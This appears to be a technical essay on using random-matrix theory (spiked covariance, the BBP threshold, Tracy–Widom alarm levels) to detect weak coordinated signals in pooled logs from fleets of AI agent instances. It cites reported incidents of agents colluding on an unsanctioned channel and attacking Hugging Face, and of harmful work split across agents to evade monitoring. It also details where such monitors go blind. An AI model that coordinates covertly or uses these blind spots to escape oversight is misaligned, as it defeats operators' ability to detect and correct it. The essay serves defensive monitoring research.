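# Detecting weak shared signals across many AI model instances: what spiked-covariance theory implies for fleet-wide monitoring

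## The monitoring problem and the statistical model

A fleet is all the running copies (instances) of one or a few AI models whose logs one operator can pool. Fleet-wide monitoring means pooling those logs and searching them for behaviour that no single log reveals. Some of the mathematics for this search already exists in the statistics of large, noisy tables of numbers. Its central result is a threshold, which Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved for one class of large tables in *Phase Transition of the Largest Eigenvalue for Nonnull Complex Sample Covariance Matrices*. In these tables, a faint pattern common to many rows leaves the usual measure of the strongest pattern statistically unchanged until the faint pattern passes a definite strength.

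### Loud signals and faint ones

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators worked from a dump of the board and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 of API credits.

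That signal was strong. The messages were in text, and anyone who looked at the board would have noticed the activity. The heavy traffic over several days suggests, but does not prove, that nobody was reading the channel at the time.

In a fleet of several thousand instances, a few hundred might each wait slightly longer before certain tool calls, or lean slightly towards certain phrases, all in the same way. Each log would look ordinary on its own, because instances differ from one another by much more than this shift. Statisticians model such a faint shared signal as a small component along one common direction in the logs of many instances.

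There is already some evidence that monitoring instances one at a time is not enough. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* classes collusion and cascading failures as population-level phenomena. The foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of GTG-1002, where Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers had split harmful tasks across a system of agents. Split tasks differ from a weak shared signal because the pieces may have nothing statistical in common, but in both cases the evidence exists only in data pooled across instances.

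### From logs to a data matrix

The operator first turns each instance's log into numbers by computing p features from the log for an hour or for one task. These could be features such as the number of tool calls, the average pause between actions, the length of replies, or the coordinates of a text embedding (a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists). The p numbers form the instance's log vector. Stacking the log vectors of n instances gives a data matrix X with n rows and p columns. The ratio p/n, called the aspect ratio γ, matters more than either number alone. With 2,000 instances and 500 features, γ is 0.25.

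The first of two adjustments made before any analysis is centring, which subtracts from each column its average over the fleet, so that every entry becomes a deviation from typical behaviour. If every instance carried the hidden behaviour to exactly the same degree, centring would remove it completely, and nothing computed from the centred matrix could recover it. To detect it, the operator would have to compare this week's averages with those from a trusted earlier period. Covariance methods find behaviour that only some instances show, or that all instances show in differing amounts.

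Scaling then divides each column by its standard deviation, because a feature measured in milliseconds would otherwise dominate one measured in minutes. *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone, 2001) notes that statisticians often recommend this step, but that its main theorem does not directly apply to columns standardised this way. Johnstone offers an ad hoc repair, which multiplies each standardised column by an independent random length so that pure noise again fits the theorem's assumptions.

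In practice, standardizing the data can also erase the signal. If the whole signal is in one feature, dividing that column by its own standard deviation brings its variance back to one. Using the standard deviation from a reference period instead avoids this.

### Covariance, eigenvalues and principal components

The variance of a feature is the average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and near zero when they are unrelated. A covariance matrix lists the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. Here is an invented example for three features, in units where ordinary noise has variance 1.

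| | Tool calls | Reply length | Pause before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reply length | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Pause before acting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives (1.6, 1.6, 1.6), so "all three features up together" is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.6. Any vector at right angles to (1, 1, 1), such as (1, −1, 0), is left unchanged, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

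Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the data along the corresponding eigenvector. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. In the example, PCA on the true covariance matrix would return the direction (1, 1, 1) first, with a variance of 1.6, compared with 1 for noise alone.

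With three features, this signal can be noticed without PCA, since each pair has a correlation of about 0.17. PCA becomes useful when the same signal is spread over many features. If the extra variance of 0.6 is spread evenly over 300 features, the covariance of any two falls to 0.6/300, or 0.002. A correlation estimated from 1,000 instances has a random error of about 0.03, so the signal is too weak to detect in individual pairs. It is also too weak to detect in single logs, because in a typical instance it shifts each feature by only about 0.045 of a noise standard deviation. But the variance along the common direction is still 1.6, so PCA can in principle detect the signal by combining all 300 features.

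The operator does not know the true (population) covariance matrix and has only the sample covariance matrix, S = XᵀX/n, whose eigenvalues scatter even when the data contain no pattern. Johnstone gives an extreme example with ten rows and ten columns of independent noise. Every population eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues ranged from 0.003 to 3.07. An operator who did not know how noise behaves would mistake the 3.07 for a strong pattern.

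### False alarms and power

A hypothesis test guards against mistaking noise for a signal. The null hypothesis is that there is no hidden signal. The analyst picks a test statistic, here the largest sample eigenvalue, and works out its distribution when the null hypothesis is true, which is called the null distribution. An observed value far into the upper tail of this distribution counts as evidence of a signal.

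Johnstone's 2006 review, *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, gives an example in which ten observations on ten features have a largest sample eigenvalue of 4.25. Three simulated samples of pure noise gave lower values (2.91, 3.40 and 3.50), but three draws are far too few to estimate how often noise would exceed 4.25. Under the theoretical null distribution, the probability is 6%, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis at the customary 5% level.

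The 5% in that standard is a false-alarm rate, the probability that the test raises an alarm when no signal is present. That rate may be tolerable for a single scientific study, but a fleet monitor that runs every hour would produce about 1.2 false alarms a day. A rate of 0.1% would reduce that to roughly one every six weeks. However, a stricter false-alarm rate requires a higher cut-off, which lowers the test's power, the probability of an alarm when a signal of a given strength is present. More real signals then go unnoticed, so the absence of an alarm means little until someone has calculated the monitor's power against the signals that matter.

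All of this depends on having the right null distribution, which is harder to get for real logs than for simulated noise. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges an error of this kind in its analysis of public data from thousands of agents that wrote to a small German-language wiki over about six weeks in mid-2026. One test was supposed to check the true agent labels, but the candidate pairs had already been filtered using those labels. The observed statistic therefore had to equal the highest value the null model could reach, whatever the agents had done, so the result carried no information even though it looked overwhelming.

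### The spiked covariance model

To calculate power, an analyst needs a description of the data when a signal is present. The standard one is the spiked covariance model, which Johnstone introduced in 2001. In Johnstone's version a fixed number of population eigenvalues are greater than 1 and all the rest equal 1. The large ones are the "spikes". With a single spike the population covariance matrix is

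Σ = I + θvvᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents uncorrelated noise of variance 1 in every feature. The unit vector v is the direction of the shared signal, meaning the mix of features it affects. The signal strength θ is the extra variance along v, in units of the noise variance. The eigenvalue along v is 1 + θ, and every other eigenvalue is 1. The table of three features above has this form, with θ = 0.6 and v = (1, 1, 1)/√3.

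The formula comes from a simple account of how one log vector arises. Write the log vector of instance i as

xᵢ = √θ · sᵢ · v + zᵢ,

where zᵢ is noise and sᵢ is a score, a single number that says how much of the signal instance i carries. Let the scores have mean 0 and variance 1 across the fleet, independently of the noise. The covariance matrix is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. The signal part contributes θvvᵀ, the noise part contributes I, and the cross terms average out to zero. Johnstone's review derives the model this way with normally distributed scores. In a fleet where some instances carry the signal and the others do not, the scores take only two values (after centring), but the covariance keeps the same form.

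*Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) describes the two parts as a low-dimensional "signal covariance" and an isotropic noise covariance, meaning noise that is equally strong in all directions. Most of the simplification is in the noise covariance. Applied to a fleet, the plain Gaussian model makes the following assumptions.

- The rows are independent. Once the signal is set aside, knowing how one instance behaved gives no help in predicting another. For copies of one model this is doubtful from the start. In an experiment that Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes, 18 out of 30 agents that came online together gave a code branch exactly the same name.
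- Every feature has the same noise variance. Scaling is an attempt to make this true, and it works only as well as the estimates of scale.
- The features are uncorrelated apart from the signal. Raw log features rarely are: an instance that makes more tool calls will usually also run for longer and write more.
- The noise has light tails, so that values many standard deviations from the mean almost never occur. Johnstone's 2001 paper uses the normal distribution. It also mentions tables of word counts by document as a use of the same matrix methods, and calls that example "far from the Gaussian". Many log features are counts of much the same kind.
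- The signal has one fixed direction. Every instance that carries it shifts the same features in the same proportions for the whole period that the logs cover. (Models with several spikes relax this a little, but the number of directions has to stay small.)

Some violations of the model's assumptions can cause false alarms, because dependent rows, correlated features and heavy tails can each produce a large top eigenvalue in a fleet with no hidden signal. Drift in the signal's direction instead makes a real signal harder to find, because it spreads the signal's variance over several eigenvectors.

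Even if every assumption held, detection could still fail. In the simplest case, the top sample eigenvalue separates from the noise only when θ exceeds √γ. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) stresses that below such a threshold, ordinary PCA fails even with perfectly Gaussian data.

### Detection and recovery

An alarm based on the largest eigenvalue is used only for detection, which means deciding whether the logs contain a shared signal. Estimating the direction v, or identifying the instances that carry the signal, is called recovery.

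Johnstone's review rightly treats tests on eigenvalues separately from the estimation of eigenvectors. In classical statistics, where p stays fixed while n grows, the estimated direction converges to the true one. When p grows in proportion to n, a gap between them remains however large the dataset becomes, and it closes only as the signal gets stronger. An operator can therefore be nearly certain that a shared signal is affecting many instances and still have a poor idea of which features are involved.

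For a monitoring team, the difference is partly financial. METR's credits, which also paid for experiments, come to about $300 for each transcript in its main dataset. At that rate, if an alarm covered 5,000 logs and gave no direction, reading them all would cost $1.5 million. With a recovered direction v, the team can rank the logs by how far each one lies along v and start at the top. The ranking is only as good as the estimate of v, and the team can't tell from an eigenvector why the instances moved together. A change to a shared prompt can produce the same pattern as covert coordination.

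### Existing uses of the model

No published study appears to apply spiked-covariance theory to the logs of a deployed AI fleet. Recent work that applies it to language models analyzes activity within a single network. *EigenTrack* (2025) and *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) compute covariance matrices from a model's hidden activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text, and look for departures from noise that might indicate a hallucination. These data come from one model, so the results apply to a fleet only by analogy. The wiki study has the right kind of data, with many agents in one shared log, but the tests it describes concern relations between agents and the timing of their actions.

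Finance offers a closer but discouraging precedent. Johnstone's review describes a simulation that Stephen Brown published in 1989, with settings taken from New York Stock Exchange data. Four common factors drove the returns of every security. With 80 time periods and between 50 and 200 securities, PCA could pick out the dominant market factor but not the other three. Matthew Harding later showed that those three fell below the threshold, so the top eigenvalues did not reveal them even though they affected the whole portfolio.

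In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe statistical detection with partial visibility as "at an early stage", along with related methods for noticing when groups of agents accumulate capability or coordination. They are writing about open environments, where agents from many organisations interact and no platform between them collects the data. A company that monitors its own fleet is better placed because it already has the logs.

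## When a shared signal separates from noise

To set an alarm on the largest eigenvalue, an operator needs to know how large it gets through noise alone. In Johnstone's ten-by-ten table, noise alone produced a largest eigenvalue of 3.07. For large tables, both this noise level and the strength at which a shared signal starts to stand out depend only on the aspect ratio γ.

### How far noise alone spreads the eigenvalues

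Suppose a fleet has no shared signal and every log feature is independent noise with variance 1. Along any direction chosen in advance, the sample variance is close to 1. With 5,000 instances, its standard error is √(2/5,000), or 0.02. But PCA directions are computed from the data, and when p is large, the sample variance is far above 1 along the first direction and far below 1 along the last ones.

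Marchenko and Pastur described the outcome in 1967. As n and p grow with p/n held at γ, the histogram of the sample eigenvalues settles into a fixed shape, with density

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx) for x between a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

This range is the bulk, and b is the bulk edge. The table gives it for a fleet that records 500 features per instance.

| γ | Instances | Lower end of bulk | Bulk edge |
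|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 4 |

The eigenvalues still average 1, and their standard deviation is √γ. More data narrows the bulk only if it lowers γ, so doubling both the instances and the features leaves the spread unchanged. With more features than instances (γ above 1), a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the rest fill the range from a to b.

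The density describes where nearly all the eigenvalues fall, but a few could still fall outside its range. Geman showed in 1980 that, for noise, the largest eigenvalue also converges to b. According to Johnstone, later work showed that this requires the noise to have a finite fourth moment, which very heavy-tailed data lack.

A shared signal hardly changes the shape of the bulk. An inequality in *Spectrum of deformed random matrices and free probability* (Capitaine and Donati-Martin, 2016) implies that a single signal, however strong, changes the share of eigenvalues below any given level by at most 1/p, where p is the number of features. With 500 features, that is 0.2 percentage points. An operator will therefore learn almost nothing by comparing this week's histogram with last week's, and has to look at the few eigenvalues at the ends.

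### Setting the alarm level

The bulk edge is a limit for infinitely large tables. In a real fleet, the top noise eigenvalue falls a little above or below it, so an alarm set exactly at the edge would go off in nearly 20% of noise-only samples.

Johnstone's 2001 theorem describes this scatter. Take the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, subtract

μ = (√(n − 1) + √p)²

and divide by

σ = (√(n − 1) + √p) · (1/√(n − 1) + 1/√p)^(1/3).

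For large n and p the result follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which Craig Tracy and Harold Widom had already found for the largest eigenvalue of a random symmetric matrix. Its distribution function is

F(s) = exp(−½ ∫ [q(x) + (x − s)q(x)²] dx), with the integral running from s to infinity,

where q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³ and behaves like the Airy function, a standard special function, for large x. Nobody works this out by hand. Software tabulates it much as it does the normal curve. The distribution has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27, with 5% of it above 0.98 and 1% above 2.02.

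The sample covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, so the alarm level for a 1% false-alarm rate is (μ + 2.02σ)/n. With 5,000 instances and 500 features, μ/n is 1.732 and σ/n is 0.0072, which puts the alarm level at 1.739 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 1.747 for 1%. Both levels are just above the bulk edge because the scatter is tiny in a table that size. The gap is larger in a small table. For ten observations on ten features, the edge is 4 but the 5% level is about 4.32, so the value of 4.25 in Johnstone's later example was not significant even though it lay outside the bulk.

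The scatter is small because the density of eigenvalues falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the edge. The expected number of eigenvalues within a distance d of the edge is therefore proportional to p times d^(3/2). The top few eigenvalues lie at the distance where that number is about 1, so d is proportional to p^(−2/3). The error of an ordinary average shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the sample size to the power −1/2.

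Johnstone checked the approximation with 10,000 simulated noise tables of each of several sizes. The share of results below the approximation's 99% point was 98.8% for 5 × 5 tables, 99.1% for 10 × 10 and 99.2% for 400 × 100. So when the noise is independent and Gaussian, the alarm level can be set reliably whatever the size of the fleet.

### The BBP transition

Now let some instances carry a shared signal of strength θ along a direction v, so that the population covariance is Σ = I + θvvᵀ. As n and p grow, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to

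- (1 + √γ)², the bulk edge, if θ ≤ √γ
- (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) if θ > √γ.

The detection threshold is √γ. Mathematicians call the change in behaviour there the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005). An eigenvalue outside the bulk is called an outlier.

Below the threshold the signal leaves the scatter unchanged as well as the limit. The top eigenvalue keeps the Tracy–Widom distribution it would have had with no signal at all, whatever the exact value of θ. In a very large fleet, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would then raise an alarm about 1% of the time with the signal present, which is no better than drawing lots. (Other statistics can do a little better there.)

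Above the threshold, the eigenvalue moves away from the edge slowly at first. The second limit minus the first is (θ − √γ)²/θ, so near the threshold the gap grows with the square of the excess. A signal 10% above the threshold produces a gap one quarter as large as a signal about 21% above it.

The scatter changes too. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, restate the result that Bai and Yao proved for a single outlier, whose scatter is Gaussian. For real data with noise variance 1 its standard deviation is approximately

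(1 + θ) · √(2(1 − γ/θ²)/n).

This shrinks as n^(−1/2), the ordinary rate. If the noise variance is σ² instead of 1, the threshold for the extra variance becomes σ²√γ.

A signal can produce an outlier even when its true variance lies inside the bulk. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, the population variance along v is 1.5, while noise alone produces sample eigenvalues up to 1.73. But PCA can tilt its direction slightly away from v to pick up chance variation in the noise on top of the signal, which raises the sample eigenvalue to 1.8. An operator who treated 1.8 as the true variance along v would estimate θ at 0.8, which is 60% too high.

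The limit formula can be solved for θ to remove this bias. An outlier at λ corresponds to

θ = ½ · [λ − 1 − γ + √((λ − 1 − γ)² − 4γ)],

which for λ = 1.8 and γ = 0.1 gives 0.5, as it should.

### Why there is a threshold

Baik and colleagues derived the critical value through a long calculation and wrote that "we do not have an intuitive reason yet" for it. They offered a heuristic from a related model of longest paths through a random grid, in which a path along a single favoured line competes with paths that wander over the whole grid. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, later gave a much more direct explanation that reduces to one equation.

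Let W be the sample covariance matrix of the noise alone, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₚ. Adding the signal turns W into Σ^(1/2) W Σ^(1/2), which has the same eigenvalues as WΣ = W + θWvvᵀ. The term θWvvᵀ has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector.

A number z is an eigenvalue of the new matrix when the determinant of zI − W − θWvvᵀ is zero. If z is not already an eigenvalue of W, the factor zI − W can be divided out. What remains is the condition θvᵀ(zI − W)⁻¹Wv = 1. Written in terms of the eigenvectors of W, it becomes

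Σₖ vₖ² · λₖ/(z − λₖ) = 1/θ,

where vₖ is the component of v along the k-th eigenvector and the sum runs over all p of them.

Gaussian noise has no preferred directions, so v is spread roughly evenly over the eigenvectors of W, and each vₖ² is close to 1/p. The left-hand side is then close to T(z), the average of λ/(z − λ) over the Marchenko–Pastur density. To the right of the bulk, T falls as z increases, so it is largest at the bulk's right edge, where it equals 1/√γ.

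With γ = 0.1, this maximum is 3.16. A signal with θ = 0.5 produces an outlier at z = 1.8, where T(z) = 1/θ = 2. A signal with θ = 0.2 produces no outlier, because that would require T(z) = 5, and T never reaches 5 outside the bulk. In general, when y is less than 1/√γ, the solution of T(z) = y is z = (1 + y)(1 + γy)/y. Substituting y = 1/θ gives the outlier's location, z = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

The threshold exists because T stays finite at the edge, and T stays finite because the noise eigenvalues thin out there. If they piled up at the edge, or kept a constant density right up to it, T would grow without limit and even the weakest signal would produce an outlier. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi extend the argument to almost any shape of bulk, which matters when the ordinary variation of the features is uneven and the simple threshold √γ no longer applies.

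In a finite fleet, the sum diverges as z approaches the largest noise eigenvalue, so the equation always has a solution above that eigenvalue. A weak signal therefore raises the top eigenvalue, but by no more than the ordinary Tracy–Widom scatter, and the operator has no copy of W to compare with.

### How much the top direction reveals

For recovery, the operator's first estimate of v is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, and the usual measure of its quality is the squared overlap. This is the square of the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction, so it is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one at right angles to the truth. It converges to

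(1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ) if θ > √γ, and to 0 otherwise.

The numerator is zero at the threshold, so the overlap starts at zero and grows as θ rises. When a signal just above the threshold triggers an alarm, the direction reported with it is nearly all noise. In Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's argument, the overlap depends on the slope of T at the outlier's position. A steeper slope gives a smaller overlap, and the overlap is zero at the bulk edge because the slope there is infinite.

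The table compares four signals of increasing strength at γ = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.316. The last column gives the probability that the estimated direction has the right sign for a given feature, once the direction's overall sign (which PCA leaves arbitrary) has been set correctly. This calculation assumes that the signal shifts every feature by the same amount, some up and some down.

| θ | Top eigenvalue | Squared overlap | Angle to true direction | Right sign for a feature |
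|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.732 | 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.35 | 1.736 | 0.14 | 68° | 66% |
| 0.5 | 1.800 | 0.50 | 45° | 84% |
| 1 | 2.200 | 0.82 | 25° | 98% |

The signal with θ = 0.2 does not show up in either the eigenvalue or the direction. At θ = 0.35 the signal is above the threshold, but its eigenvalue exceeds the bulk edge by only about 0.003. With 5,000 instances the 1% alarm level is 1.747, so the monitor would usually miss this signal even though it is above the threshold.

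At θ = 0.5, the test would detect the signal about 99 times in 100, because the outlier eigenvalue is 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.023, which puts it a little over two standard deviations above the alarm level. The estimated direction is still 45 degrees from the true one. Half of its squared length comes from noise, and it has the wrong sign for about one feature in six. The list of affected features doesn't become trustworthy until θ = 1, about three times the threshold.

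Examining the same eigenvector more closely also cannot separate its accurate half from its erroneous half. Johnstone's 2006 review reports an observation by the statistician Debashis Paul that, for Gaussian data, the erroneous part of the estimate points in a uniformly random direction at right angles to v, so it has no pattern by which an analyst could identify it. To improve on PCA, an analyst needs outside knowledge about v, for example that the signal affects only a few features.

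The operator can at least judge how bad the estimate is by calculating θ from the outlier's position and the overlap from θ. In the fleet of 5,000, a reading exactly at the 1% alarm level corresponds to a θ of about 0.39 and a squared overlap of about 0.28. Near the edge, this calculation is only rough because a small error in the eigenvalue produces a much larger error in θ.

Common rules of thumb for PCA would not pick out these signals either. One is to look at each component's share of the total variance. In Johnstone's example from human genetics, with 38 genes at 400 places in Europe, the first component accounted for 27% of the variance. With 500 features of variance 1, an outlier eigenvalue of 1.8 accounts for only 0.36%, compared with 0.2% for an average component and about 0.35% for the largest that noise alone would produce.

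### From Johnstone's question to the general theorem

In 2001, Johnstone analyzed 162 recordings of one speech sound, "dcl", by about 50 men, with the strength of the sound measured at 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues clearly stood apart from the rest. This led Johnstone to ask whether a few large population eigenvalues would raise the others, which would make it wrong to judge the fourth by the noise distribution.

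Johnstone proved that when the population has r spikes, the (r + 1)th largest sample eigenvalue tends to be smaller than the largest eigenvalue of pure noise with p − r features. An analyst who has found r signals can therefore test for another against that noise distribution, and the test will, if anything, be too cautious. In the speech data, the fourth eigenvalue was 3,447, well above the noise distribution's 99% point of 1,768, and the test rejected pure noise for every eigenvalue from the fourth through the twelfth. Johnstone concluded only that the variances were not all equal. The cause could be nine further signals or an uneven baseline, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

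Johnstone's theorem gave the noise distribution but did not show how large a spike had to be to produce an outlier. Physicists studying learning from examples had found such a threshold in the 1990s, which they called "retarded learning", using non-rigorous methods. Péché then proved that when n = p, the largest sample eigenvalue still follows the Tracy–Widom distribution if the spikes have population eigenvalues below 2. The 2005 paper showed that 2 is the critical value in that case and covered all ratios with at least as many samples as variables.

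That proof covers complex Gaussian data, which occur in wireless communication, but logs consist of real numbers. The proof is limited to complex data because the calculation relies on an exact formula for an integral over complex rotations, and no real counterpart is known. Baik and colleagues conjectured that real data would have the same critical value and the same rates of scatter, but different limiting distributions.

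Baik and Silverstein (2004, journal version 2006) settled the critical value in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. Their theorem gives the limits for real and complex data and for every γ. The noise must be independent and identically distributed with a finite fourth moment, but it need not be Gaussian. Each signal above the threshold produces its own outlier. Baik and Silverstein also compared the formula with simulated data for γ = 0.5 and two signals, θ = 2 and θ = 3, using both Gaussian noise and coin-flip noise that takes only the values 1 and −1.

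| | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Gaussian, 2,000 × 1,000 | 3.78 | 4.59 |
| Coin flips, 2,000 × 1,000 | 3.76 | 4.67 |
| Gaussian, 200 × 100 | 3.55 | 4.66 |
| Coin flips, 200 × 100 | 3.62 | 4.71 |

Each result comes from a single draw, and the signals are far above the threshold of 0.71, where the formula works best. Still, the results show that the formula is already usable with 200 rows and that noise far from Gaussian makes little difference.

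The theorem also covers unusually small population eigenvalues, which occur when instances vary less than normal along some direction, as they might if a hidden rule made them all behave alike. When γ is below 1, such an eigenvalue produces an outlier below the bulk if it is smaller than 1 − √γ. For γ = 0.1, the variance along that direction would have to fall below 0.68. When γ is above 1, no such outlier appears. An alarm on the largest eigenvalue alone will miss this kind of conformity, so an operator who wants to catch it must also monitor the smallest eigenvalue.

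Debashis Paul independently worked on the same problem at the same time, for real Gaussian data with γ below 1. Paul's 2007 paper also established the formula for the overlap and the Gaussian scatter of an outlier. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi then extended the eigenvector result to smallest eigenvalues and to other kinds of bulk.

For non-Gaussian data, proofs of how sample eigenvalues scatter around their limits came later than proofs of the limits themselves. Féral and Péché (2008), in *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population*, proved that below the threshold the largest eigenvalue still follows the Tracy–Widom distribution for a wide class of real and complex data, provided that the entries are symmetric about zero and have light tails. Above the threshold, their result for real data also requires the fourth moment to match the Gaussian one. Some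 such condition is needed because, as Bai and Yao had shown, the variance of an outlier depends on the fourth moment of the noise, even though its position does not. In monitoring, the alarm level is therefore more robust to non-Gaussian noise than the power calculation.

### Conventions that differ between papers

The same threshold appears in several forms in the literature, so copying a formula without checking its symbols can give a badly wrong answer. The table shows what each source's symbol stands for, its value in a fleet with ten instances per feature, and the threshold in that source's notation. The symbols ℓ, α, π and l all denote the population eigenvalue, 1 + θ.

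| Source | Symbol | Value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baik and colleagues | γ² = samples/variables | γ = 3.16 | ℓ > 1 + 1/γ |
| Johnstone, 2006 | γ = variables/samples | γ = 0.1 | ℓ > 1 + √γ |
| Baik and Silverstein | c = variables/samples | c = 0.1 | α > 1 + √c |
| Féral and Péché | γ = samples/variables | γ = 10 | π > 1 + 1/√γ |
| Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi | c = variables/samples | c = 0.1 | l − 1 > √c |
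| Sakuma and Valeau | c = variables/samples | c = 0.1 | θ > σ²√c |

With noise variance 1, every row gives θ > 0.316. Someone who put the 2005 paper's γ of 3.16 into √γ would get 1.78 and wrongly conclude that the monitor can't detect a signal until it is more than five times the true threshold. Reading the threshold on 1 + θ, which is 1.316 here, as a threshold on θ makes the monitor look about four times less sensitive than it is.

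Johnstone's 2006 review also contains two slips. It omits the square on the left-hand side of the overlap formula, which would change the error at θ = 0.5 from 45 to 60 degrees. It also describes the top sample eigenvalue as biased low, although its own formula puts that eigenvalue above the population value.

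## What the threshold means for fleet size and signal strength

An operator has to convert the threshold θ > √γ into a number of instances to judge whether a fleet is large enough for a covariance test. The counts below are calculated from the published theorems, so their accuracy depends on the assumptions of the plain model.

### Amplitude and instance count

Suppose that a fraction ε of the instances (the participation fraction) carries the signal. The log vector of each participant moves a distance a along the direction v, in units of the noise standard deviation, but the sign of the move varies. Half of the participants might pause longer and write less than usual, while the other half pause less and write more. The shifts then average out to zero, and the signal shows up only as extra variance along v. That variance is the average squared shift over the whole fleet, so θ = εa². Putting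 this into θ > √(p/n) gives

n > p/(ε²a⁴).

With 1,000 features, an amplitude of 0.1 and every instance taking part, θ is 0.01, and n must exceed 1,000/0.0001, or 10 million. If the signal is spread evenly over the features, it moves each one by about 0.003 noise standard deviations. An outlier only begins to form at 10 million instances, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would need about 18 million to catch the signal 99 times in 100.

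The required number of instances is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the signal strength a, so it falls from 625,000 at a = 0.2 to 1,000 at a = 1.

A better test would not help much if the operator knows nothing about the direction. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) explains that when v is equally likely to point anywhere, no test can reliably tell signal from noise below √γ, a result it credits to Onatski, Moreira and Hallin. The same scale appears in the more general problem of testing for any departure from a known baseline covariance. According to *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020), no test has dependable power against departures much smaller than √(p/n), where the size of a departure is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single spike, that size is θ. Cai and Ma (2012) worked out this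 boundary for the case where p/n stays bounded, in *Optimal hypothesis testing for high dimensional covariance matrices*.

The 10 million rows can include repeated logs from the same instances. A fleet of 10,000 instances that each log one vector per hour produces that many rows in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This assumes the hours are independent, and the requirement rises if they are not.

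If each participant keeps the same sign from hour to hour, the operator can do far better by averaging each instance's rows first. Averaging over M hours leaves the shift unchanged and divides the noise variance by M, so a² becomes Ma² in the new noise units. The condition is then Ma² > √(1,000/10,000), which 32 hours are enough to meet. But averaging also preserves harmless lasting differences between instances, such as those that come from serving different customers.

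### What it is worth to know the direction or the sign

The operator needs so many instances, 10 million, because they know neither the direction of the signal nor its sign in each instance. The table shows the number of instances needed with and without this knowledge, again for p = 1,000, a = 0.1 and full participation. The top left entry is the detection threshold. The other three cases have no sharp threshold, so their entries show the number of instances at which the signal is three standard errors above its noise level.

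| | Sign varies between instances | Same shift in every instance |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown direction | 10,000,000 | 13,400 |
| Known direction | 180,000 | 900 |

If the operator knows the direction v and every instance shifts the same way along it, the operator can detect the shift by comparing averages. Projecting each log vector onto v gives one number per instance, with mean a and variance 1. The average of n such numbers has a standard error of 1/√n. For the shift to equal three standard errors, a must be 3/√n, so n = 9/a², or 900 instances when a = 0.1.

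If the operator knows v but the sign varies, the projections average zero and the signal shows up only in their variance, which is 1 + a². The standard error of a sample variance is about √(2/n), so detecting the extra a² at three standard errors requires n = 18/a⁴, or 180,000 when a = 0.1. The number of features doesn't matter in either case, because the operator measures only the projection onto v.

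If the direction is unknown but the shift is the same everywhere, the operator can average the log vectors, subtract the known baseline mean, multiply the result by √n and take its squared length. Noise alone gives a squared length with mean p and standard deviation √(2p). The shift raises the mean by na². Setting this increase equal to three noise standard deviations, 3√(2p), gives n = 3√(2p)/a², or about 13,400.

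*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) uses the same squared length to show that on the order of √p/a² samples are enough, and proves that no algorithm can succeed with a smaller order. So both entries in the top row are within constant factors of the best possible for an operator who knows nothing about v.

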